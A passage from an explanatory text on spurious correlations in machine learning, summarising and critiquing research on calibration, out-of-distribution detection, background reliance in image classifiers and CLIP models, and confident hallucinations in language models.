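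Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, its outputs are a linear function of the input plus a constant. If someone multiplies an input by a larger and larger number α, the result eventually stays in one region, and the difference between the outputs for two classes becomes

$$z_{\text{cow}}-z_{\text{camel}} = a\alpha + b$$

Unless a is exactly zero, this difference grows without limit and the confidence approaches 100%. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, the confidence is 73% at α = 2 and 99.3% at α = 10.

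This result matters less for photographs. Pixel values have a fixed range, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence. A cow on a beach also isn't far from the training data in this sense, since both the cow and the sand may look familiar. The result is more relevant to inputs such as a laboratory measurement entered in the wrong units.

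Hein and colleagues also proposed a training method that enforces low confidence on images far from the training data. It looks for the most confident prediction near each such image and penalises it. They report that this lowered confidence there with about the same test error. The method would not correct the cow-or-camel model, because that model makes its confident errors on ordinary photographs.

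### Temperature scaling

In 2005, researchers found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues later showed that this was no longer true of newer designs. On CIFAR-100, the average confidence of LeNet, an older five-layer network, closely matched its accuracy, but the average confidence of a 110-layer ResNet was much higher than its accuracy.

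Their main remedy, temperature scaling, divides all of a network's outputs by the same number T before applying softmax:

$$\text{confidence} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Developers choose the temperature T that minimises cross-entropy on a held-out validation set. With two classes whose logits differ by 5, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence from 99.3% to 92.4%. The order of the classes stays the same, so temperature scaling doesn't affect accuracy. The table shows some of Guo and colleagues' results, with ECE in per cent.

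| Dataset | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 4.6 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 16.53 | 1.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet | 4.85 | 2.02 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 5.48 | 1.86 |
| Bird species | ResNet-50 | 9.19 | 1.85 |
| News articles, 20 topics | Averaging network | 8.02 | 4.11 |

More flexible corrections weren't better. One that fitted a full matrix instead of a single number raised the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.49% because it overfitted the validation set of 5,000 images.

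Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence that comes from overly large outputs, but Guo and colleagues assume that the validation and test data have the same distribution. The cow-or-camel model is already calibrated on its validation data, so its best temperature is 1, which changes nothing. Temperature scaling also couldn't change "camel" to "cow", even if the developer knew about the shift. A very high temperature would bring every confidence down to about 50%, which matches the model's accuracy in use but makes its probabilities useless.

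### Calibration under shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested how well models stay calibrated when the data changes. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities to the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also tested networks on rotated digits, unfamiliar newsgroup topics and altered advertising data. As the shift increased, both accuracy and the quality of the predicted probabilities got worse with every method they tested.

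Temperature scaling worked well on the original test images and under small shifts, but its ECE rose significantly under larger ones. It was still much better than no correction on the distorted images. On the advertising data, where Ovadia and colleagues replaced categories at random, it did worse than no correction on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes.

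The best method overall was an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of several networks trained from different initial weights. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks but found that five gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't help under medium or large shifts, so the extra parameters alone don't explain the improvement.

Ensembles lower confidence when their members disagree. In the underspecification experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, for example, the networks gave different answers for many of the unfamiliar photographs. But if the background is a strong cue in the training data, every member may learn to use it. Ten copies of the cow-or-camel model would all give 83% for "camel", so their average would also be 83%. The distortions that Ovadia and colleagues used don't test this case, because blurring a photograph leaves the cow on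 the same background.

Later work on pretrained models for satellite and other geospatial images also found limits to these corrections. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), one model had an ECE of 0.400 under heavy cloud, and temperature scaling on clear images barely changed it (0.403). Ensembles helped but left large errors. A classifier based on Gaussian processes, placed on top of the pretrained model, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy.

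### Underconfident image models

Not all newer networks are overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) note in *Beyond Overconfidence* that *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found Vision Transformers and other leading models of the time to be better calibrated than their predecessors and to hold up better under distribution shift. It seemed that accuracy and calibration might improve together.

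Hekler and colleagues compared three newer models, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, with three older ones. On ImageNet, the newer models were more accurate but had higher expected calibration error (ECE). ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for a Vision Transformer. The newer models' errors were mostly due to underconfidence, meaning the models were right more often than their confidence implied. Temperature scaling lowered ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016.

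As image distortion grew stronger, the older models' ECE rose and the newer models' ECE fell. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test photographs, ECE also rose for the older models, by 0.016 to 0.051, and fell for the newer models, by 0.022 to 0.037.

The fall in ECE is partly due to the model's initial underconfidence, which offsets the overconfidence that the shift adds. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 86% and an average confidence of 77%, and a shift lowers these to 71% and 69%. The model goes from 9 points underconfident to 2. If a developer had first raised its average confidence to 86% and the shift had then lowered it by the same 8 points, the model would be 7 points overconfident.

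Hekler and colleagues found that recalibration can increase calibration error. Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 under the two most intense levels of distortion. Cancellation is only part of the explanation, though, because confidence also rose less relative to accuracy in the newer models than in the older ones.

The ImageNet pattern didn't hold on four medical image datasets, where convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whether the designs were old or new. A hospital therefore can't assume that a newer model will be well calibrated on its images.

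Some models are underconfident simply because of the scale of their outputs. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that applying softmax directly to the similarities that CLIP, or a similar model called SigLIP, computes between images and descriptions gives nearly uniform probabilities. With two classes and similarities of 0.3 and 0.2, for example, the higher probability is only 52.5%. Dividing the similarities by a small temperature first corrects much of this. The low confidence therefore isn't evidence that CLIP recognises when a background is misleading. The same paper describes ordinary classifiers as typically somewhat overconfident under shift.

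### Low calibration error with shortcuts

Good calibration doesn't show that a model uses core features. *The Reliability Paradox* (Bihani and Rayz, 2025) studies this in five pretrained language models, including BERT, fine-tuned for eight text classification tasks.

In one study, researchers counted a prediction as relying on a shortcut if at least one of the three words that contributed most to it was also among the top 5% of words most strongly associated with the predicted label in the dataset. One model misclassified an article about relations between the United States and "oil-rich Venezuela" as business news instead of world news.

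On AG News, a dataset of news articles on several topics, all five models had an ECE of about 0.01, even though between 92% and 97% of their predictions relied on shortcuts by this definition. The shortcuts mostly led to correct answers, so the high confidence was justified on that dataset. The same confidence might not be justified on articles from a different period, when different words are associated with each topic.

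Bihani and Rayz claim that better-calibrated models tend to use more shortcuts, but their results don't consistently support this. In question classification, BERT relied on shortcuts most often (97.4%) and had by far the highest expected calibration error (0.39).

The ECEs for their two-class tasks are also hard to interpret. On film reviews, one model had an F1 score, a measure similar to accuracy, of about 94% but an ECE of 0.45. A two-class model's confidence can't be below 50%, so an ECE that high would require the model to be right nearly all the time with confidence barely above 50%. That ECE would make more sense if the calculation had used the probability of one fixed class instead of the model's confidence.

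Their definition of a shortcut is also broad enough to include "awesome" in a positive review, which is a reasonable word to rely on. It is safer to conclude that a model can have a low ECE while relying heavily on words that may not predict the label elsewhere. The cow-or-camel model is a clearer example, since it has an ECE of zero and always follows the background.

### Familiar backgrounds with unexpected objects

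Another safeguard, called out-of-distribution detection, uses a detector to reject inputs that belong to none of the classes, such as a photograph of a boat among photographs of birds. The detector gives each input a score, such as the classifier's confidence, and rejects it if the score falls below a threshold. Developers often set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images.

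A detector that rejects images below a confidence threshold can fail with the cow-or-camel model. Suppose the model receives a photograph of an empty beach, and the shape evidence favours neither animal. The sand alone gives odds of 19 to 1 for "camel", or 95% confidence. A threshold that accepts 95% of the training images can't be higher than 82.6%, because 23% of those images have only that confidence. The detector therefore accepts the beach photograph, and the model labels it a camel.

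Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested this by training networks on versions of Waterbirds with different proportions of birds on the matching background. They then showed the networks landscapes without birds and unrelated images. A detector scored each image using the network's outputs before softmax. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images that the detector wrongly accepted when it accepted 95% of familiar ones, with the standard deviation over four runs in brackets.

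| Unfamiliar images | 50% matching | 70% matching | 90% matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water without birds | 59.9 (12.4) | 74.2 (13.1) | 74.4 (12.5) |
| Other scenes, iSUN dataset | 19.7 (10.7) | 43.2 (12.5) | 57.4 (15.5) |
| Other scenes, LSUN dataset | 22.6 (12.1) | 43.3 (16.7) | 52.7 (13.7) |
| House numbers, SVHN dataset | 15.3 (5.1) | 25.5 (8.1) | 43.9 (23.8) |

Images with familiar backgrounds were the hardest to reject at every level of correlation. The networks classified 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds, which is strong evidence that they were responding to the background. In a similar test on CelebA, where most people with grey hair in the training set were men, a network classified 86.5% of bald men as having grey hair.

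Ming and colleagues conclude that a stronger spurious correlation makes detection much worse. The evidence is better for the unrelated images than for the bird-free landscapes, where the increase from 59.9% to 74.4% is about the size of the standard deviation. The detector also accepted most of the landscapes even when the background was unrelated to the label in training, so part of the difficulty must come from how closely these images resemble the training data.

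A detector can instead measure how far an image's internal features are from those of the training images. At 70% matching, one such method wrongly accepted 0.8% of unrelated images, compared with 47.5% for a detector that used confidence. For landscapes without birds, the rate fell only from 74.7% to 69.4%, because a lake without a bird shares most of its features with a lake that has one.

They also prove that a classifier that uses the background can be arbitrarily confident about an image with no relevant object. In their model, the unexpected object doesn't affect the decision. Confidence depends only on the background and the class frequencies, so a strong enough background signal can raise it to any level below 100%. The proof shows that such inputs exist but not how often they occur, though the experiments suggest that they are common.

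### Confident false statements by language models

Language models can make the same kind of error about facts. Researchers call plausible but false statements hallucinations, and often try to detect them by looking for signs of low model confidence. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested how such detectors perform when a spurious correlation supports the false statement.

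In one study, researchers invented 20,000 people, each with a name and six attributes, such as birth city, university and employer. For each attribute, they used the value assigned to the person's surname with probability ρ and a random value otherwise. They then trained small language models from scratch on short biographies of 10,000 of these people.

To test the detectors, Wang and colleagues asked the model about the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training data and of people who didn't exist, whose names differed from real entries only in the middle name. Some detectors used the model's probabilities, and others its internal activations. Several worked well when ρ was zero, but their performance fell sharply as ρ approached 0.9. The results were similar when they added the biographies to the training of an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model.

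Confidence stops being useful for detecting guesses when a spurious correlation is strong. Suppose there are 100 possible birth cities, and ρ is the strength of the correlation between surname and city. A model that has memorised someone's biography can give the right city a probability close to 100%. For an unknown person, the best guess is the city that goes with the surname, which has probability ρ + (1 − ρ)/100. This is 1% when ρ is zero, so a detector can easily tell a guess from a memory. When ρ is 0.9, it is 90.1%, which is close to the confidence of a memorised answer.

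The guess is fairly reasonable, because it would be right about 90% of the time if the unknown people were real and came from the same population. It becomes a confident error when someone doesn't fit the pattern, much like the cow on sand. There is no right answer for a person who doesn't exist, and the model would have to detect that it was guessing.

Wang and colleagues also trained the models to answer "I don't know" to questions about unknown people. As ρ rose, the models refused fewer of these questions. They also answered fewer questions correctly about people they had been taught about, almost entirely because they wrongly refused to answer. Models with 1 billion parameters did no better than those with 100 million.

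A theoretical result in the paper suggests that the problem is hard to avoid. It applies to kernel regression, which predicts from similarity to the training examples and approximates some very wide networks. In the setting analysed, 99% of the labels in one part of the input space follow a pattern, while the labels in another part are random. Under certain conditions, a predictor that fits every training example and still generalises well will be confident about new inputs in the first part. A predictor that only memorised its examples would have low confidence on all other inputs, which would make it easy to check, but it would be unable to generalise.

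To test larger models, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Nobody can set ρ for these models, so the researchers measured how often the subjects of a question and the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. Models gave more consistent answers and rated their own confidence higher when this overlap was greater.

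In one example, a model had to name the academic society that elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The overlap with "computer scientist" was 0.0785 for the wrong answer and 0.0099 for the right one.

This evidence is weaker than the experiment with invented people, because answers with high overlap may be correct more often, which would partly justify their higher average confidence. The detector results are more telling. In the group with the greatest overlap, most detectors were barely better than chance at separating right from wrong answers, at least for the two smaller models, where the team could test the full range of detectors. Overlap also isn't the same as a spurious correlation, since true facts often connect things that appear together.

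Training a model to report its confidence more accurately may help, but the improvement doesn't fully carry over to new subjects. In *CALIBER* (2026), language models trained on mathematics problems became better calibrated on GPQA and TriviaQA, two question sets outside that training data, but their confidence still didn't match their accuracy.

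## What ordinary changes in photographs cost

Researchers have measured how much accuracy image classifiers lose when objects appear on new backgrounds or in newly collected photographs. Pasting an object onto another background shows the effect of the background alone, whereas new photographs usually differ in several ways at once.

### Swapping backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) edited ImageNet photographs to separate objects from their backgrounds. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish, with 5,045 training images and 450 test images per class. They made background-only images by blacking out a box around the object or covering the box with a strip of nearby scenery. They also cut objects out along their outlines and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs.

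Networks trained only on backgrounds correctly classified about 40 to 50% of test images, compared with 11% for guessing. They did about as well on the original photographs as on backgrounds without objects. Some of this accuracy probably came from the size of the covered box, which indicates how large the object was. A network trained only on objects against black still scored about 23% on the background images.

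Pasting can itself cause errors, because it leaves rough edges and sometimes traces of the old background. Xiao and colleagues therefore pasted each object onto another background from its own class and onto one from a random class. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between these two tests. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet and of one trained on only the nine classes.

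| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Background only | 17.8 | 43.6 |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| Background gap, in points | 6.0 | 14.3 |

The first network's accuracy was 19.9 points lower on random backgrounds than on the original photographs. It was already 13.9 points lower on backgrounds from the right class, which leaves a gap of 6 points between the two kinds of replacement background. Without this control, the background's effect would have appeared more than three times as large. Across all the networks that Xiao and colleagues tested, the gap was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes.

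The researchers couldn't explain why training on ImageNet led to a smaller gap. Dividing the nine classes into 144 narrower ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more images of the same classes made almost no difference.

They also searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class. This is a worst case, since a photographer would rarely come across that background.

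In another analysis, a network classified about 35% of the original images correctly only when the object was on its own background. That figure may be too high, because the analysis treated failure on a random background as dependence on the original one, and pasting the object may itself have caused some of those failures.

Training on objects with random backgrounds largely stopped the network from relying on the background. Accuracy on such images rose by 17.3 points, and accuracy on backgrounds alone fell to about 15%. The network did worse on the original photographs, however, because it had lost a cue that was useful there.

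Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet were better at guessing the class from the background alone, but their background gaps also tended to be smaller. They were evidently better at using both the object and the background.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, didn't reduce the background gap. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models on images with and without the spurious cues typical of their class. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest effective robustness, which is how much better a model does under a shift than its ordinary accuracy would predict. A 2022 NeurIPS conference paper on 20 models also found that adversarially trained classifiers rely more on backgrounds than ordinary classifiers do.

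A linear classifier with weights w shows one possible reason. An attacker who can move the input by up to ε can reduce the margin by up to ε‖w‖, so training against such attacks favours small weights, much like an L2 penalty. In the regression example based on Bombari and Mondelli's formula, such a penalty moved weight from the core feature to the spurious one, though deep networks may behave differently.

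### ObjectNet

Barbu and colleagues built ObjectNet (2019) from photographs of everyday objects, deliberately varying the background, rotation and viewpoint. The dataset shares 113 classes with ImageNet, covering 18,574 images. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), the best recognition models of the time scored about 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

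Background, rotation and viewpoint all changed together, so this drop doesn't show how much each contributed. Another difference is that ImageNet photographs often show a single isolated object, while ObjectNet photographs usually show several. A network that names a bowl instead of the banana next to it would be marked wrong, even though both are in the picture.

Borji tested this by drawing boxes around the labelled objects and giving networks only the contents of the boxes. In *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), this raised accuracy by about 20 to 30 percentage points for all six networks he tested, and bananas became one of the easiest classes. In his later paper, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), accuracy on bananas was 26.9% with the full image and 70.3% with only the box.

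The improvement was only about 10 to 15 points over the results that Barbu and colleagues had published, because Borji's networks did worse than theirs on the full images. He suspected the reason was that he hadn't averaged predictions over several versions of each image. He calculated that a gap would remain even if cropping added 25 points to the best published results.

As with the camera traps, cropping does more than remove the background. Here it also removes competing objects, so it gives only a rough limit on how much the background reduced performance. The remaining gap presumably includes the effects of rotation and viewpoint, which change how the object itself looks.

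Better networks have also narrowed the gap. In tests by D'Amour and colleagues, BiT models were right about twice as often on ObjectNet as ResNet-50s. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), which introduced the network, reports a further solid improvement when the objects are cropped.

### ImageNetV2

Recht and colleagues (2019) repeated the procedure behind ImageNet as closely as they could to create a new test set, ImageNetV2. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original test set.

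The explanation involved how Recht and colleagues had chosen the images. ImageNet's creators gathered candidate photographs from sources such as Flickr and showed each one to several paid annotators, who picked out the ones that matched a label. An image's selection frequency is the share of annotators who picked it, so images with a high selection frequency are easy for people to recognise. Recht and colleagues measured this for new candidates from Flickr, usually with ten annotators per image, and then chose ten images per class so that the selection frequencies matched those in ImageNet.

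Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, noticed that ten annotators give only a rough measure of how often an image gets picked, and that the errors don't cancel out. For example, suppose every image is either easy or hard, and annotators pick easy ones 90% of the time and hard ones 50% of the time. Suppose also that easy images make up 80% of ImageNet, which has already been filtered, but only 20% of the new candidates.

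The chance that exactly eight of ten annotators pick an image is 19.4% if the image is easy and 4.4% if it is hard. If an image with this result comes from ImageNet, Bayes' rule gives a 95% chance that it is easy. If it comes from the new candidates, the chance is only 52%, because many more of them are hard and some of those were picked eight times by luck. At the same measured frequency, the new images are therefore harder on average.

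Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simple model in which the true selection frequency s follows a beta distribution, with parameters α + 1 and β for ImageNet and α and β for the candidates. With n annotators per image, matching produces the mixture

$$p_{\text{new}}(s) = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{candidates}}(s)$$

If α and β are both 2, a test set made with ten annotators is 71% like ImageNet and 29% like the unfiltered candidates. With 40 annotators, the ImageNet share rises to 91%, but adding more annotators never brings it to 100%.

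Engstrom and colleagues remeasured the frequencies with 40 annotators per image. The average was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, whereas Recht and colleagues had reported 71% and 73%. Because Engstrom and colleagues had screened their annotators more strictly, they also repeated the matching on the original data with five annotators instead of ten. The loss of accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected under their explanation.

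The researchers then estimated how models would do on ImageNetV2 if its images were as easy to recognise as ImageNet's. The original drop in accuracy averaged 11.7 points. Reweighting the images by the new measurements reduced it to 5.7, and a standard correction for the remaining measurement error reduced it to 4.6. The final estimate, which models the true frequencies directly, was 3.6 points, give or take 1.5.

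About 70% of the drop therefore came from harder images. The other 3.6 points could have come from some other difference between the two sets of photographs, or from researchers having spent years choosing models by their scores on the old test set. Engstrom and colleagues couldn't separate these two explanations.

ImageNetV2 shows that even carefully repeating the way a test set was built can change its difficulty without anyone noticing. As with the X-rays from different hospitals, researchers could not identify the cause from the drop in accuracy alone.

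### Animals in unusual places

CLIP and similar models, which learn from captioned web images, did well on many test sets built to expose weaknesses of ImageNet models. Wang, Lin and colleagues suspected that such tests overstated CLIP's robustness, so they built one around CLIP's own weaknesses in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024).

To build the CounterAnimal dataset, researchers collected 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website for sharing observations of nature. They removed poor images and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then tested a CLIP model on every combination of animal and background, and kept an animal if accuracy varied by more than five points between backgrounds. For each animal kept, they labelled the photographs with the highest-accuracy background "easy" and those with the lowest-accuracy background "hard".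 The dataset contains 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 animals.

The CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% of those on grass. It recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky and 41.8% of those in trees. The table gives accuracy in per cent for several models choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 labels. LAION and DataComp are collections of captioned web images, and only DataComp is strictly filtered. The last column is calculated from the accuracies.

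| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to choose the photographs | LAION, 400 million | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 | 92% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 | 75% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 | 90% |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 | 85% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp, 1 billion | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 | 88% |
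| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 | 66% |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 | 70% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger CLIP models (lower in the LAION rows) and filtered training data reduce reliance on spurious features, but that more data alone does not. The drop for ViT-B/16 was 20.9 points when trained on 400 million LAION images and 20.0 points when trained on two billion.

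Whether size helps depends partly on the measure. The larger models made fewer errors on both easy and hard photographs, but their errors still rose by 85 to 90% on the hard ones, and in proportion they did no better than smaller models. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for effective robustness, which takes into account a model's accuracy on the easy photographs.

Wang and colleagues also found that ImageNet models had smaller drops than CLIP models, but the comparison is biased against CLIP because they chose photographs on which a CLIP model failed. An ImageNet model would probably look worse on photographs chosen for its own failures. The choice also seems to exaggerate the drop for the CLIP model used to select the photographs. That model lost 30 points, while the same type of network lost 22 to 24 when trained on other data. Wang and colleagues introduced this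 bias deliberately because they wanted a test for CLIP, and they left the model used to select the photographs and its training data out of their analyses of scale.

### How much the background explains

An animal in an unusual place may also look different. A vulture spreads its wings in the sky but usually folds them in a tree. Flamingos were harder to recognise in the sky than in water, perhaps partly because a flying flamingo doesn't look much like a wading one. Selecting photographs by a model's accuracy would pick up these differences in appearance as readily as the effect of the background.

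Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* by cutting out the animals, placing them on grey and enlarging them. For a CLIP ViT-L/14, this reduced the gap between the easy and hard photographs from 15.0 to 8.5 points. The remaining gap suggests that the background did not cause the whole drop. They used the correct label to choose which cut-out was the animal, but the gap was similar (8.8 points) when they chose without the label.

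They also tried AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes an outline of the object as an extra input. Its gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence, because AlphaCLIP still receives the background and is somewhat affected by it. In *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024), a smaller CLIP model scored 83.5% on the easy photographs and 68.0% on the hard ones. When shown only the animals, it scored 81.6% and 68.4%, so its gap narrowed by only about two points.

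The background therefore seems to cause part of the drop on CounterAnimal, but probably less than half. Even the fall from 15.0 to 8.5 may be partly due to enlarging the animals. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the hard photographs may simply be harder, for many different reasons.

They got a very different result on UrbanCars, a set of composites in which a car appears with a misleading background and a misleading second object. Isolating the car without using the label raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy from 87.2% to 95.2%. Using the label raised it to 100%, but that method is almost certain to succeed when there are only two possible answers. Removing the background removes most of the difficulty in composites because the same kinds of car appear on every background, whereas in photographs of wild animals, the animal changes along with the place.

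### A study of 194 models

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, used UrbanCars in a much broader comparison of 194 public models that, like CLIP, classify an image by matching it with descriptions. The models had between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters and 24 sets of training data among them, and none received further training for the tests.

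They measured ordinary accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars. In UrbanCars, the model has to tell city cars from country cars. A city car might appear on a country road next to a cow, or a country car on a city street next to a traffic light. The car type, background and second object together define eight groups.

The table gives rank correlations. A value of 1 would mean that the larger model always did better, and a value of 0 would mean that a model's size did not help predict its rank.

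| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training images | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Large models tend to be newer and to have better training data, so these correlations don't isolate the effect of size. Sarridis and colleagues therefore compared larger and smaller models within 11 series that each kept the same training data, image resolution and general design. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons, by 2.6 points on average. On CelebA it did better in 10 and worse in 16, and scored 0.6 points lower on average. On UrbanCars it did better in 12, worse in 13 and the same in one, and scored 4.2 points lower on average.

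The average of −4.2 is weak evidence that size does harm. Individual changes range from −48 to +35 points, with a standard deviation of about 24. The 26 comparisons also aren't independent, because they include every pair of models within a series. One series of four models scored 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4% as size increased. It accounts for six of the comparisons but shows no clear trend.

The average change on UrbanCars from the smallest model in a series to the largest is −10.8 points, counting each series once. All five series from the SigLIP family, which Google trained on its own web data, got worse. Of the other six, four improved by 6 to 8 points, one didn't change and one fell by 46. The harm may therefore be specific to a few families.

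Worst-group accuracy in this kind of test also depends on more than the background. Suppose a model ignores the background entirely but is biased toward the descriptions of city cars, and gets 95% of city cars and 40% of country cars right. Its worst-group accuracy is 40%, even though it uses no spurious feature. The choice of descriptions can change this bias. With a different set of 80 prompt templates, the correlation between size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 0.19 instead of 0.05. For 194 independent models, a correlation of 0.19 would be clearly above zero.

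The prompts might also explain why Rubinstein and colleagues found 87.2% for a CLIP model trained on OpenAI's data, while models trained on those data averaged 48.7% in the larger study.

Model size correlated with accuracy at 0.52 when the background and second object both fitted the car, but at only 0.16 when neither did. The number of training images correlated with accuracy at 0.53 and 0.54 in the same two cases. This suggests that larger models gained mostly where the surroundings helped, while more data helped about equally in both cases. But 0.16 is still positive, so it isn't evidence that larger models are generally worse at handling misleading surroundings.

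### Is curated data the answer?

Sarridis and colleagues emphasise training data over size. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset, averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, while those trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, an uncurated dataset of similar size, averaged 54.1%. The researchers attribute the 25-point gap "to curation alone".

Their own results make that doubtful, because the averages mix different kinds of model. DFNDR-2B comes from the same project as MobileCLIP2, a family of models that averaged 80.1%, so the effect of the data can't be separated from that of the design. The CommonCrawl average covers scores from 26.8% to 70.8%. The two smallest CommonCrawl models in the matched comparisons scored 70.8% and 69.2%, much closer to the DFNDR average.

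DFNDR-2B differs from an uncurated dataset both in its choice of images and in the extra training signals its creators added, a step called dataset reinforcement. Models trained on DFN-2B, which was filtered in a similar way but not reinforced, averaged only 62.8%.

Other pairs of datasets give mixed results. DataComp-1B, which is filtered, and CommonPool-1B, which Sarridis and colleagues describe as unfiltered, both averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars. On CelebA, however, DataComp-1B averaged 81.1% and CommonPool-1B averaged 52.7%. MetaCLIP2-2.5B is curated but averaged 49.7% on UrbanCars, below CommonCrawl.

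The evidence from CounterAnimal is somewhat cleaner because it includes the same network trained on different data. A ViT-L/14 lost 16.0 points on the hard photographs when trained on LAION's two billion images and 9.4 when trained on DataComp's one billion. Filtering evidently made the model more accurate, but its errors still rose there by about the same proportion with either dataset. Curated data seem worth choosing for accuracy alone, but it is less certain that they make a model rely less on the background.

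The two studies' findings on scale also conflict. Wang and colleagues found that larger models helped and more data didn't, while Sarridis and colleagues found nearly the reverse. The studies used different measures and tested different problems, polar bears on grass in one and cars pasted next to cows in the other, so neither result justifies a general rule about scale.

ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide for choosing a model. Three models in the larger study scored between 83.0% and 85.0% on ImageNet, but their worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars were 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%. A developer would learn more from testing a model on photographs from the intended setting than from the number of parameters or the name of the dataset.

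### Objects that the scene suggests

Generative vision-language models answer questions about an image in their own words rather than picking from a list of labels. Many combine CLIP's image network with a language model, so they may make the same mistakes as CLIP. Wang and colleagues tested two of them on CounterAnimal, with 20 possible answers per photograph. MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell from 48.0% on the easy photographs to 39.7% on the hard ones, and LLaVA 1.5's fell from 40.1% to 30.1%.

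These drops of 8 and 10 points are smaller than those of most CLIP models, but the two models made far more errors on the easy photographs. The CLIP scores reported for 20 possible answers may also come from the harder test with 1,000, because the two sets of scores are identical to two decimals. Removing 980 wrong answers should have raised the scores at least a little.

Such models can also name objects that aren't there, an error called object hallucination. Wang and colleagues describe earlier work in which CLIP matched images with the names of objects that usually appear with the ones shown. Other researchers found similar failures in LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 and linked hallucinations in generative models to images that CLIP had matched with the wrong text.

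The cow-or-camel model made a simple version of this error when it labelled the empty beach a camel. A model that has learned that most laid tables include a fork may also report a fork on a table laid with chopsticks. Developers will miss such errors if they check only whether a model finds the objects that are there.

The more recent *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) varies how well an object fits its surroundings instead of only comparing common with rare backgrounds. It reports that recognition declines steadily with semantic distance, which is roughly how unrelated the object and its surroundings are in meaning. As a control, the study also places the cut-out objects on plain black, plain white and random noise with the same balance of coarse and fine detail as natural images. If a model recognises an object on all of these but not in an unlikely scene, the failure can't be due to the object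 alone.

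## What language models pick up from the form of a text

In text, the misleading feature can be a single word, the length of a sentence or its grammar. Researchers have studied such features most closely in natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The two main datasets for this task are SNLI and MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on MultiNLI.

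### How annotators leave clues

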